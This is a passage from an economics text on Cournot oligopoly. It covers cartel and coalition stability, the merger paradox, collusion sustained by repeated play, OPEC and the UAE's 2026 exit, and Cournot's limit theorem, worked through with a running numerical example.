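When one firm leaves, the market becomes a duopoly between that firm and the rest of the cartel. Each side earns A²/(9b), or 1,600 in the example, regardless of the original number of firms. A member of the full cartel earns A²/(4Nb), so leaving is profitable if 4N is greater than 9, which is true for three or more firms. With three firms, the leaver's profit rises from 1,200 to 1,600. With two, it falls from 1,800 to 1,600 because the other firm no longer restricts its output.

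With two firms, open exit is less profitable than secret cheating because it gives the other firm a chance to respond. With three firms, the two strategies are equally profitable, because the remaining pair was already making 40 units, which is also its best output as one side of a duopoly. With five firms, open exit is more profitable, earning 1,600 against 1,296. The other four had planned to make 48 units, but once they know that they face an independent rival, their best joint output is 40, which raises the profit of the firm that left.

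Smaller cartels are also unstable. By a common test, a cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming all other firms stay where they are. Let k be the number of firms in the cartel and j the number of independent sellers, counting the cartel as one. A member earns A²/(k(j + 1)²b) and would earn A²/((j + 2)²b) outside, so it stays only if k is at most ((j + 2)/(j + 1))². That limit is 2.25 when the cartel has no outside rivals and about 1.78 when it has one, and it keeps falling as the number of rivals grows. Since a cartel needs at least two members, only a cartel of both firms in a two-firm market passes the test.

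This result depends on how the outsiders behave. If the model instead has the cartel set the price and the outsiders take it as given, then with any finite number of firms there is always some cartel that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

### The merger paradox

When one of three firms leaves the cartel, the two that remain earn 800 each, less than the 900 each they would have earned if there had never been a cartel. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, showed that this is a general feature of the Cournot model and applies equally to mergers. Firms that merge can earn less in total than they did as separate competitors. Economists call this the merger paradox.

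A merger can lower the merging firms' combined profit, even though the merged firm could keep producing what its parts produced before, because it has an incentive to produce less. Suppose three firms make 30 units each and two of them merge. If the third firm stayed at 30, the merged firm would cut its output from 60 to 45 and its profit would rise from 1,800 to 2,025. But the third firm's best reply to a smaller rival output is to expand. In the new equilibrium, each firm makes 40 units and the merged firm earns 1,600. Salant and colleagues split the effect of any merger into these two parts, which here are a gain of 225 and then a loss of 425. The third firm's profit rises from 900 to 1,600, although it only responded to the merger.

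How many firms have to merge before it pays? Again let k firms merge and leave j independent sellers, so that the market had k + j − 1 firms before. The merged firm earns A²/((j + 1)²b), and its parts used to earn kA²/((k + j)²b) in total. The merger is profitable if

(k + j)² > k(j + 1)²

Taking square roots and moving everything to one side turns this into

(√k − 1)(√k − j) > 0

The first bracket is positive for any merger of two or more firms, so the merger is profitable only when k is greater than j². If one rival stays outside, j is 2 and more than four firms must merge. If two stay outside, j is 3 and more than nine must merge. In the example with five firms, a merger of four earns 1,600, the same total as the four earned separately (4 × 400).

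The break-even share of the industry is j²/(j² + j − 1), which equals 1/(1 + 1/j − 1/j²). Since 1/j − 1/j² is at most a quarter, which it reaches when j is 2, the share is never below 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. A merger of less than 80 per cent of the firms is therefore always unprofitable in this model. The break-even share is higher still in large industries, and Salant and colleagues note that even a merger of 98 per cent of the firms can be unprofitable if the industry is big enough. A merger of all the firms is always profitable, but a merger of two firms is profitable only if they are the only two in the industry.

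Few people would accept this as a description of real mergers. Part of the problem is that every firm in the linear game has the same unit cost and no capacity limit, so two firms that merge become one seller no different from the rest. According to the paper, mergers can create savings when there are fixed costs or rising marginal costs, but these savings may be too small. In the example, a merger of two of the three firms loses 200, so closing one of their two plants would have to save more than 200 in fixed costs for the merger to be profitable.

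Differences in unit cost can also make a merger worthwhile. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) analyses cartels that produce at the cost of their most efficient member. Suppose two firms have a unit cost of 10 and a third has a unit cost of 40, with the same demand as before. In the Nash equilibrium, the two efficient firms earn about 1,406 each and the third earns about 56. If an efficient firm takes over the inefficient one and produces everything at a unit cost of 10, it earns 1,600, which is more than the combined profit of those two firms before the merger.

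The paradox also relies on the merged firm choosing its output at the same time as its rivals. Ferrarese (2017), in *Endogenous Mergers and Leadership Acquisition in Cournot Oligopolies*, lets the merged firm become the market leader, committing to its output before the others respond. A merger is then profitable however many firms take part. In the example with five firms, two of them earn 800 in total if they stay separate, 576 if they merge and all firms choose simultaneously, and 900 if they merge and lead. Meeting in more than one market can also help firms collude. Chakrabarti et al. (2020) find that, for some parameter values, the same two-firm cartel can be stable in two markets at once.

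Salant and colleagues saw several ways to interpret their result. Firms sophisticated enough to merge may not go on playing Cournot. Or perhaps some mergers do lose money. The paper mentions historical evidence that many mergers earlier in the twentieth century turned out badly, but this is weak support for the model, since mergers can disappoint for many other reasons. A third possibility is that managers choose Cournot outputs, while the executives above them foresee the result and avoid mergers that would lose money. This last idea matters for cartels, because a firm thinking of leaving one can also foresee which groups would stay together without it.

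### What a leaver expects

A firm that leaves the three-firm cartel hopes to earn 1,600 while the other two stay united. But those two would then earn only 800 each, and both would earn 900 if they separated. Once they separate, all three firms are back in the Nash equilibrium and the leaver also earns 900. A firm that foresees this will stay in the cartel and keep its 1,200.

So whether the cartel holds depends on what a leaver expects the others to do. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (2012) sets out the main assumptions that economists have made:

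- The others do their worst. They can flood the market until the price is down to cost, so leaving never pays.
- The others split up, and each plays its own best reply. The leaver gets the Nash profit, which is always less than the collusive profit, so the full cartel holds with any number of firms.
- The others stay together as one group. The full cartel then fails with three or more firms, as above.

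Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, object to the first assumption because the other firms have no reason to be so "bloodthirsty". A duopolist that breaks off negotiations can credibly expect its Nash profit, so an agreement that gives it less will not hold. Ray and Vohra work out which groups would survive instead of choosing between the other two assumptions. For each group, they check whether some of its members would gain by breaking away, given what would happen next. Groups in their model can split, but firms that have separated cannot rejoin.

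The reasoning for four firms is similar to that for three. If one firm leaves the agreement, the other three earn about 533 each if they keep colluding and 576 each if all four firms act separately, so they choose to separate. The firm that left would then earn 576 instead of its collusive 900, so it never leaves.

A cartel of five firms fails because one firm can raise its profit from 720 to 900 by leaving. If the other four stay together, they earn 400 each, the same as in the Nash equilibrium. They can do better by splitting into two pairs. There are then three independent sellers, each earning 900. The firm that left keeps all of its 900, while each member of a pair gets 450. Neither pair splits, because the other would then split too and every firm would earn 400.

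Ray and Vohra find that the full cartel also fails with six, seven or eight firms, but holds again with nine. They suspect that this pattern might recur as the number of firms grows, but do not prove it. A large cartel holds when all the attractive smaller groupings are unstable, and adding firms can make this condition fail or hold again.

Their result counts against a common belief among economists, which they trace to Ronald Coase, that people who have full information and can write binding agreements will exploit every gain from cooperating. The five firms have full information and could sign an enforceable contract to share the monopoly profit of 3,600. They still fail to collude fully, because each would rather be the one outside the agreement. However, this result depends heavily on the ban on rejoining. The three groups that form earn a total of 2,700, so they would all have a reason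 to renegotiate if they could.

Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, found a similar boundary in a different way. Economists had long assumed that a few sellers would maximize their joint profit and that many would compete. Selten wanted to derive this difference from a theory. In his model, each firm first decides whether to take part in cartel bargaining, without knowing what the others have decided. Those that take part can then form cartels with enforceable quotas. Selten concludes that "4 are few and 6 are many", as the paper's subtitle puts it, and calls five the dividing line.

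A simplified calculation suggests why the line falls about there. Suppose that all firms but one form a cartel and fix their total quota before the outsider chooses its output. The cartel's most profitable quota is 60 units. The outsider's best reply is 30, which gives a price of 40 and earns the outsider 900. If every firm joined the cartel, each would earn 1,200 with three firms, 900 with four and 720 with five, so staying out is more profitable only when there are five or more firms.

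The number five has appeared in three places, for different reasons. In the merger paradox, it is the industry size with the lowest break-even share. For Ray and Vohra, it is the smallest number at which the firms left behind can regroup in a way that suits the leaver. In the calculation just given, it comes from the cartel's ability to commit first. Other bargaining rules can even reverse the effect of having more firms. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements in a Cournot Setting* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Porteiro, 2006) models firms that combine step by step, through agreements between two parties at a time. It shows that, with the same linear demand and constant costs, the firms always end up in a single cartel if there are enough of them to begin with and they are sufficiently patient. So how many firms are too many for a cartel depends on the bargaining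 rules as well as on demand and costs.

Even when the full cartel fails, smaller groups may recover some of the profit that firms lose by competing. Piliouras (2010), in *A Learning Theoretic Approach To Algorithmic Game Theory*, studied linear Cournot games in which identical firms can form coalitions. He found that even the worst stable arrangement can raise prices and profits significantly above their levels without coalitions. For example, when Ray and Vohra's five firms form two pairs and one firm stays alone, total profit is 2,700, compared with 2,000 in the Nash equilibrium. Buyers pay 40 a unit instead of 30, the same price as in a market with three firms.

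## How repetition can sustain collusion

In a single play, a firm that cheats on a collusive agreement faces no later consequences. Most real sellers meet the same rivals year after year, so a firm that overproduces now may earn lower profits later. That threat can sustain an agreement that no court would enforce, and it can keep output down even when the firms have never made an agreement.

### A known last year

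If the two firms in the example know they will compete for exactly ten years, both produce the Nash output of 40 in year ten, because there is no later year in which to punish anyone. In year nine, both firms know they will produce 40 in year ten whatever happens now. Neither can therefore reward or punish the other, so they produce 40 in year nine as well. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to year one.

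This way of reasoning is called backward induction. Rasmusen's *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and to Selten's 1978 chainstore paradox. A chain store with branches in 20 markets might hope to scare off later competitors by fighting the early ones. But it will not fight the last one, because there are no later competitors to scare off. Fighting the 19th is therefore pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

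For Cournot firms, the argument depends on the single-play game having only one Nash equilibrium. If it had two, and both firms preferred the same one, they could play that one in year ten as a reward for restraint in year nine. The argument also rules out empty threats, such as a threat to flood the market in year ten if a rival cheats in year nine, because the firm would lose money by carrying them out. Game theorists exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no firm would gain by departing from its plan at any point, even after someone has cheated.

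Backward induction cannot start if there is no known last year. The firms need not expect to last for ever, as long as every year might be followed by another. Whether they can sustain collusion depends partly on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. This can include the risk that the market disappears as well as interest. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that there will be no next year, δ is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86.

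### Returning to the Nash output for ever

The simplest punishment comes from Friedman's (1971) *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). Each firm makes its collusive output as long as every other firm has always done so. Once any firm cheats, all the firms make the Nash output forever. The threat is credible because, in each later year, the Nash output is each firm's best reply to the others' output.

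In the two-firm example, a cheater earns 2,025 instead of 1,800, a gain of 225 in one year. From the next year on, it earns 1,600 instead of 1,800, so it loses 200 every year. Those losses are worth 200 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which adds up to 200 × δ/(1 − δ). The firm therefore sticks to the collusive output if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 225/200 = 1.125

The number on the right is the temptation ratio r. It is r for any number of firms, since the gain from cheating divided by the yearly loss is the inverse of the Friedman index. Solving for δ gives

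δ ≥ r/(1 + r) = (N + 1)² / ((N + 1)² + 4N)

| Firms | Ratio r | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 56% |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.75 | 33% |

The last column assumes that the firms discount only because of interest. At an interest rate i, the discount factor is 1/(1 + i), and the condition becomes i ≤ 1/r. The highest interest rate at which collusion holds is therefore 1/r, the Friedman index.

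MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a chapter of course notes on the repeated linear game, points out that the critical discount factor approaches one as the number of firms grows. For any given discount factor, the threat of punishment therefore fails to deter cheating once there are enough firms. Yet at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, with outputs chosen once a year, up to 37 firms can sustain collusion in the model. It is hard to believe that 37 independent firms could tacitly share monopoly profits, so impatience is probably not what usually prevents collusion.

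Slow detection matters more. A period in this model is the time rivals take to notice cheating and respond. If that takes three years instead of one, a 10 per cent annual rate becomes 33 per cent per period, and the largest number of firms that can sustain collusion drops from 37 to nine.

Firms whose discount factor is below the critical value can still collude partially. MIT OpenCourseWare works out the lowest output that the threat of Nash reversion can support. In the two-firm example, each firm can cut its output below 40 by up to 160δ/(9 − δ) units, to a minimum of 30. With a discount factor of 0.5, each makes about 30.6 units and earns just over 1,799, almost the full collusive profit. Even with a discount factor of 0.25, each earns about 1,741. Partial collusion is easier to sustain because, as in a single play, firms are much less tempted to break an agreement to make a smaller cutback.

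### A harsher but shorter punishment

With a discount factor of 0.5, the future losses from Nash reversion are worth 200 today, less than the 225 gained by cheating. A different punishment can support full collusion at the same discount factor. Suppose after any cheating both firms make 50 units for one year and then go back to 30. At 50 units each, the price is 30 and each firm earns only 1,000. If either firm departs from the plan during the punishment year, the punishment starts again the next year.

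The firms must be willing to follow this plan both while they collude and while they punish.

| | Collusive year | Punishment year |
|---|---|---|
| Planned output | 30 | 50 |
| Profit from following the plan | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Most profitable deviation | 45 | 35 |
| Profit from deviating | 2,025 | 1,225 |
| Gain this year | 225 | 225 |
| Loss next year | 800 | 800 |
| Value of that loss today | 400 | 400 |

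In both columns, a firm that deviates faces a punishment year next year instead of a collusive one, which costs it 800. At a discount factor of 0.5, that loss is worth 400 today, well over the 225 the firm gains by deviating. The gain is the same in both columns because 30 and 50 are equally far from the Nash output of 40.

This plan works for any discount factor of at least 225/800, or about 0.28, compared with 0.53 for Nash reversion. At a lower discount factor, no other one-year punishment with equal outputs would work either, because a milder one would not deter cheating in the collusive years and a harsher one would make refusing to carry it out too tempting.

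To a firm with this discount factor, a year at 50 units followed by a return to 30 is worth the same as a steady 1,400 a year, less than the 1,600 it would get from playing the Nash equilibrium forever. The firms accept such a bad year only because collusion resumes after it. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found that the most effective punishments that treat all firms alike have this "stick-and-carrot" form. In a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), he adds that the carrot, the collusion that follows the punishment, is the most profitable that such punishments can support, so solving for one gives the other. Punishments that treat firms differently have a much more complicated structure, and he could not describe them as fully.

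MIT OpenCourseWare also analyses price wars in which firms drive the price to zero for several periods. If a firm stops producing to save its costs, the war restarts. When unit costs are low, the best such war supports exactly as much collusion as the best one-period punishment.

A weakness of all these plans is that punishing also reduces the punishers' profits. After someone has cheated, both firms would rather forget about it and earn 1,800 each than spend a year earning 1,000. If they can talk, they may well agree to skip the punishment, and a firm that expects this has little reason not to cheat. Subgame perfection doesn't solve this problem, because it only requires that no firm can gain by departing from the plan alone.

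### When firms cannot see each other's output

So far, we have assumed that every firm knows exactly what the others produced. But often a firm can observe only the market price, which depends on demand as well as on total output. A low price might mean that a rival is cheating, or that buyers have less money this year.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that collusion can survive this uncertainty. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level. They then fight a price war, producing more for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. Cheating makes a low price more likely, so it raises the risk of a price war. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so only weak demand sets off price wars. The firms must still fight them, because cheating would go unpunished if they ignored low prices.

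Suppose that the two firms in the example have a discount factor of 0.9 and, for simplicity, that a firm can cheat only by making 45 units. The price falls below the trigger in one year out of ten if both firms make 30 units, and in one year out of two if one of them makes 45. A return to the Nash output for five years is then slightly too short to deter cheating, but six years is long enough. Even though neither firm ever cheats, they spend an average of six years at the Nash output for every ten years of collusion, and keep about 70 per cent of the gain from collusion.

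Faster reactions seem likely to help, since a cheater would have less time to profit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found that they can destroy collusion altogether. They studied a duopoly selling identical goods in which

- news about the market arrives continuously and with noise, not in sudden events;
- firms can change their output quickly in response;
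- the price depends only on total output, not on which firm produced it.

As the time between output decisions shrinks towards zero, the highest profit in any equilibrium they consider falls to the Nash profit.

When prices are noisy, deciding more often can make collusion harder to sustain. If firms decide every week instead of every year, the gain from cheating for one week is small, but one week's prices are also weak evidence of whether anyone cheated. When the period becomes a hundred times shorter, the gain from cheating in it falls about a hundredfold, but the risk of a false alarm in each period falls only about tenfold, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the period's length. False alarms over a whole year therefore become about ten times as common, and the price wars they cause use up the profits of collusion.

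Firms that can change their output every week cannot solve this by waiting for a year's worth of prices before judging each other, because each will adjust its output as prices come in. If early prices are high, a price war at the end of the year looks unlikely, and a firm can safely produce more. If they are low, it hopes that its rival will make some of the cuts needed to avoid a war. Both firms foresee this and overproduce from the start.

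Side payments do not help either. Firms cannot tell from a low price who caused it, so any scheme that fines one firm and pays the other gives the second firm a reason to push the price down. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe firms that take turns as monopolist, with the current monopolist staying on longer if the price drops. This discourages the idle firm from producing, but it tempts the monopolist to overproduce to prolong its turn.

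The result depends on the firms reacting very fast. If the time between decisions stays fixed and the firms become more patient, they can get as close as they like to full collusion. Collusion is easiest at some intermediate speed. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the effect of reaction speed in a laboratory. Participants played a repeated Cournot game with noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long they had to wait before changing output. When monitoring was imperfect, being able to react quickly lost its usual advantage for collusion.

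The cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid, had similar trouble. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that its members at first set a target price and checked whether the market price matched it. Prices stayed low, and the members could not tell who was responsible, although the American company ADM was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The cartel now received information about individual firms, in monthly batches, so two of the three conditions no longer held. Many other cartels have collected market-share figures, which suggests that watching the price alone is rarely enough.

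### Repetition permits collusion without predicting it

A discount factor above the critical value makes collusion sustainable but does not guarantee that firms will collude. Producing the Nash output every year, whatever has happened before, is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, at any discount factor. A great many other patterns of behaviour are also subgame-perfect equilibria when the discount factor is high enough.

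Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible set of average payoffs in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. A Cournot firm can guarantee itself only zero profit, by shutting down, because its rivals can always flood the market. In the example, almost any division of a joint profit of up to 3,600 is therefore possible. The firms could earn 1,800 each, or one could earn 3,000 and the other 600. They could also earn only 100 each, far less than in the equilibrium of the one-shot game.

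The theory does little to predict which of these will happen. Firms that want to collude have to settle on the same plan, including the same punishments, and tacit colluders have to do so without discussing it. A merger from five firms to four lowers the critical discount factor, which makes collusion possible for somewhat less patient firms. Economists who argue from this that the merger makes collusion more likely are adding an assumption. The theory is also hard to refute, because steady high prices, steady low prices and alternation between them are all consistent with some equilibrium.

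### A strategy that equalises profits

All the plans so far need every firm to follow them. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does, by using what are called zero-determinant strategies. Ueda and colleagues proved that such strategies also exist in the repeated Cournot game, including one that makes a firm's average profit equal to the average of its rivals' profits.

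A firm using this strategy produces either its Walrasian output, A/(Nb), or enough to bring the price down to zero. When it produces the Walrasian output, it never earns less than its rivals' average. If the price is above cost, the rivals produce less than the Walrasian output on average and so earn less. If the price is below cost, they produce more on average and so lose more. When the firm drives the price to zero, it never earns more than its rivals' average, because no firm has any revenue and its own costs are the highest.

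After each round, the firm switches to its other output with a probability proportional to the gap between its own profit and its rivals' average. A large lead makes it likely to start flooding the market, and a large deficit makes it likely to stop. Over many rounds, it must switch one way as often as the other, so its leads and deficits cancel out and its average profit equals that of its rivals.

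This control has limits. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can also fix the opponent's payoff at a chosen level, but Ueda and colleagues show that no strategy using two outputs can do this in the Cournot game. A rival can always earn exactly zero by producing nothing, so its payoff cannot be fixed at any other level. It can also produce so much that it makes a loss, so its payoff cannot be fixed at zero either.

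Ueda and colleagues then simulated the profit-equalising strategy against firms that learn by trial and error. The learners chose between the collusive output and the Nash output, with probabilities that depended on what every firm had done in the previous round. A single learner ended up making the collusive output every time. The strategy failed against two learners, who mostly made the Nash output and earned about 0.040 a round. They would have earned 0.050 if both had stuck to the collusive output.

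In the successful case with one learner, the two firms were not colluding, although one of them was making the collusive output. The controlling firm made its Walrasian output in about 97 per cent of rounds, and in a duopoly the best reply to that is the collusive output. In the running example, one firm makes 60 units and the other replies with 30. The total of 90 is more than the Nash total of 80, so buyers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium. Each firm in the simulation averaged a profit of about 0.054 a round, less than half the Nash profit of 0.111.

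With two learners, the strategy controls only the average of their profits, so one can still gain at the other's expense. When the controlling firm makes its Walrasian output and one learner makes the collusive output, the other learner earns 1/16 from the Nash output and 1/18 from the collusive output. If the first learner makes the Nash output instead, the other earns 1/24 from either output. The collusive output is never more profitable, and both learners drift away from it.

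The learning rule was also very simple. At each step, the program changed one of a learner's probabilities by 0.001 and kept the change if it raised the learner's profit in that round. Such a learner ignores later rounds, so it should have settled on the same output against a firm that always made the Walrasian output and never punished anyone. The simulation also had no discounting, used one set of costs and demand, and let the learners choose between only two outputs. Ueda and colleagues suggest testing other learning algorithms. They also prove that all but one of the firms could use the strategy together. They expect this would steer the last firm to the collusive output, but they have not simulated it.

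### OPEC

The best-known attempt to restrict output is by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which sets production quotas for its members. They choose quantities of a fairly uniform product and deal with one another year after year, and no court can make them keep to their quotas. In other respects OPEC is a poor match for the linear game, because its members differ greatly in costs and capacity, have political as well as commercial aims, and compete with many producers outside the organisation.

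Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera (2011), in *Testing for the cartel in OPEC*, adapted Green and Porter's model to a cartel that faces a competitive fringe of outside producers who take the price as given. Their estimates allowed the market to switch between collusive and non-cooperative periods. They found that it did switch, and that collusion measurably raised prices in some periods. From 1974 to 2004 as a whole, however, OPEC did not systematically raise prices above the Cournot level, and its behaviour on average looked most like Cournot competition with a fringe.

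This fits the idea that members mostly follow their own interests, but it could also fit collusion. In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how collusion works, so a functioning cartel with poor information would alternate between high and low prices. An average near the Cournot level would then mean that the wars were frequent or long. Economists who have used other methods disagree. Some find strong evidence of cooperation between members, and also that the formal quotas introduced in 1982 made cooperation harder to organise. Others find that, after accounting for other factors, OPEC membership makes no significant difference to how much oil a country produces. It is hard to calculate what the Cournot price would have been because good data on production costs and demand are scarce.

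The United Arab Emirates, one of OPEC's main producers and a member for 59 years, left the organisation on 1 May 2026. It also left OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia. The decision shocked markets, but *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) traces it to years of growing tension with OPEC. *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (Times of Oman, 2026) attributes this possible fall to the Emirates' departure, citing figures from the US Energy Information Administration.

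By September, the Emirates were pumping 3.917 million barrels a day, according to OPEC's figures from secondary sources. That is 470,000 barrels a day, or nearly 14 per cent, above the quota that would have applied to them in May, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), a Reuters report. The International Energy Agency's estimate is higher, at 4.4 million. The Emirates' state oil company disputes the report's data but has not supplied its own.

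Under the Cournot model, we would expect a country that leaves a cartel to increase its output, as the Emirates did. But the Emirates left during a war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began at the end of February and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts interviewed by Reuters disagreed about how much leaving had helped. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad Energy thought it clearly had, while Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects attributed the increase mainly to the Emirates' willingness to take risks and restart exports earlier than their neighbours.

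The war also makes it hard to judge whether the remaining members are keeping to their quotas. Except for Oman, the Gulf members of OPEC+ pumped less than their quotas in September, but EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026) links the shortfall to disrupted exports. A quota does not restrain a country that cannot ship that much oil. For the same reason, these members could hardly have punished the Emirates by flooding the market.

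At the end of November, the seven OPEC+ countries that coordinate voluntary output changes (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) met without announcing targets for 2027. They had left their targets unchanged since September, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026), and Iraq was negotiating for a higher ceiling. The United States had urged Iraq and Venezuela to consider leaving OPEC and had forbidden Venezuela to pay its membership dues, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *США закликали Венесуелу та Ірак вийти з ОПЕК*, citing Reuters.

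The group will calculate its 2027 quotas from baselines that are to be based on assessments of how much each country could sustainably produce, according to EconoTimes' *Seven OPEC+ Producers End Meeting Without Disclosing 2027 Oil Targets* (2026). This gives every member a reason to argue that its capacity is large. It will be easier to tell whether members will respect the new quotas once the Gulf producers can export enough to exceed them.

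## Cournot's limit theorem

Adding firms makes cheating harder to deter, but it also lowers the price when nobody tries to collude. In the Nash equilibrium of the running example, the price is 50 with two firms, 30 with five, and 11 with 119, which is only 1 above marginal cost. Cournot's limit theorem is the general result that the equilibrium price approaches marginal cost as the number of firms grows. The theorem requires certain conditions on demand and costs, such as no fixed costs, and the linear game meets them.

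Economists usually treat firms in a market with many sellers as price-takers, arguing that each firm's effect on the price is too small to matter. Osborne uses the Cournot model to check whether this argument is reasonable.

### Cournot's argument

Cournot had already noticed that the price of his costless spring water would fall towards zero as the number of proprietors grew. In the eighth chapter of *Researches into the mathematical principles*, he turned to "unlimited competition" among producers who have costs. He started from the best-reply condition, which in the linear game is

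price − marginal cost = b × q

Cournot wrote that competition has reached its limit when a producer could take his whole output off the market without noticeably changing the price. The term on the right is then negligible, so he dropped it, leaving price equal to marginal cost. He thought this was true of a great many products, including the most important ones.

In the linear game, a firm that withdraws its whole output q raises the price by b × q, which equals the margin. In the example with 11 firms, one firm's withdrawal would raise the price from 20 to 30. With 119 firms, it would raise the price from 11 to 12.

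Cournot assumed that each producer was small instead of deriving this from the number of producers. It can be derived for N identical firms with a constant unit cost. In equilibrium, the firms together never produce more than the Walrasian total, because the price would then be below cost and each would do better to shut down. They share output equally, so each produces at most 1/N of the Walrasian total. The margin between price and unit cost equals each firm's output times the steepness of the demand curve, so it shrinks to zero as N grows, provided the steepness has an upper limit. Uchiyama notes that Cournot also did not formally prove his suggestions about which kinds of cost the theorem requires.

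The firms in this argument never become price-takers. Even the smallest knows that selling more will lower the price, and chooses its output accordingly. Serrano (2023), in *Comment on Nomidis “Revisiting Cournot and Neoclassical Economics”*, responds to a claim that later economists overlooked this and misread Cournot. He argues that they understood perfect competition to be a different model. One of his examples is William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that the rate of exchange facing a small trader in a great market is "approximately a fixed number". The word "approximately" supports Serrano, since Jevons would not have needed it if he thought the rate was truly fixed.

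### The linear case

In the linear game, the Nash total is N/(N + 1) of the Walrasian total, which is A/b. The shortfall, A/((N + 1)b), is exactly one firm's output and shrinks as N grows.

The price exceeds cost by A/(N + 1). This margin falls below any chosen positive amount m when there are more than A/m − 1 firms, which proves the theorem for the linear game. In the example, a margin below 1 requires more than 119 firms.

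| Firms | Output of each | Total output | Price minus cost | Deadweight loss | Loss as share of maximum surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1,800 | 25% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 800 | 11% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 450 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 50 | 0.7% |
| 119 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.007% |

Most of the fall in price comes from the first few firms. A second firm lowers the price by 20, while the 108 firms added between the last two rows lower it by only 9 in total.

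Deadweight loss is proportional to the square of the margin, so it falls faster than the margin as N grows. It equals 1/(N + 1)² of the maximum surplus. Going from two firms to five halves the margin and cuts the loss by three quarters.

A market can therefore be almost fully efficient while the price is well above cost. With 11 firms, buyers pay 20 for a good that costs 10 to make, but the deadweight loss is under 1 per cent. Compared with perfect competition, buyers lose 1,150, of which 1,100 goes to the firms as profit. Whether 11 firms are nearly competitive depends on whether we judge by the deadweight loss or by what buyers pay.

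With other demand curves, the loss can be a larger share of the surplus. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005) proved in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games* that with N identical producers, the loss is at most 1/(2N + 1) of the maximum surplus if the demand curve is smooth and never gets flatter as output rises, and marginal cost never falls. For five firms, this limit is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, compared with a loss of 2.8 per cent in the linear game.

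A small change to the example produces a loss of this size. If no buyer will pay more than 30, five firms still sell 100 units at 30, and the deadweight loss is still 200. But the buyers now gain nothing from these purchases, so the maximum surplus drops from 7,200 to 2,200, and 200 is an eleventh of that. This demand curve has a kink at 30, but a smooth curve can come as close to it as we like. If more firms enter and push the price below 30, the loss again shrinks in proportion to 1/(N + 1)².

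Firms also lack information, which can matter more than market power when there are many firms. Vives, in *Information Aggregation, Strategic Behavior, and Efficiency*, studied a Cournot market in which each firm's costs depend on a random shock known only to that firm. The gap between the equilibrium price and the fully efficient price shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of firms, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many firms. Vives (2002), in *Private Information, Strategic Behavior, and Efficiency in Cournot Markets*, concludes that in large enough markets, ignoring market power is a much smaller error than ignoring private information.

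In some markets, adding independent firms does not lead to efficiency. Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal (2015), in *Competition and Efficiency of Coalitions in Cournot Games with Uncertainty*, modelled producers such as wind farms, which promise an output before they know how much they can deliver and pay a penalty for any shortfall. Each promises too little in order to avoid the penalty, however many producers there are. If they form groups, one member's surplus can cover another's shortfall, but a group also has more power over the price.

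With N producers in K equal groups, the surplus lost to market power shrinks as 1/K², much as in the linear game, while the loss from uncertainty grows as K/N. Balancing the two losses gives K on the order of the cube root of N. For 1,000 wind farms, that suggests roughly ten groups of a hundred, although the exact number depends on demand and on how variable the wind is. A single group of all the producers remains inefficient however large N is, because market power depends on the number of independent sellers. In the running example, 119 firms organised into 11 independent groups would charge 20, the same as 11 separate firms.

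### The markup formula

Economists often express the margin as a share of the price. For identical firms and any demand curve, that share is

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / (N × ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The formula is a rearrangement of Cournot's own equation for n producers.

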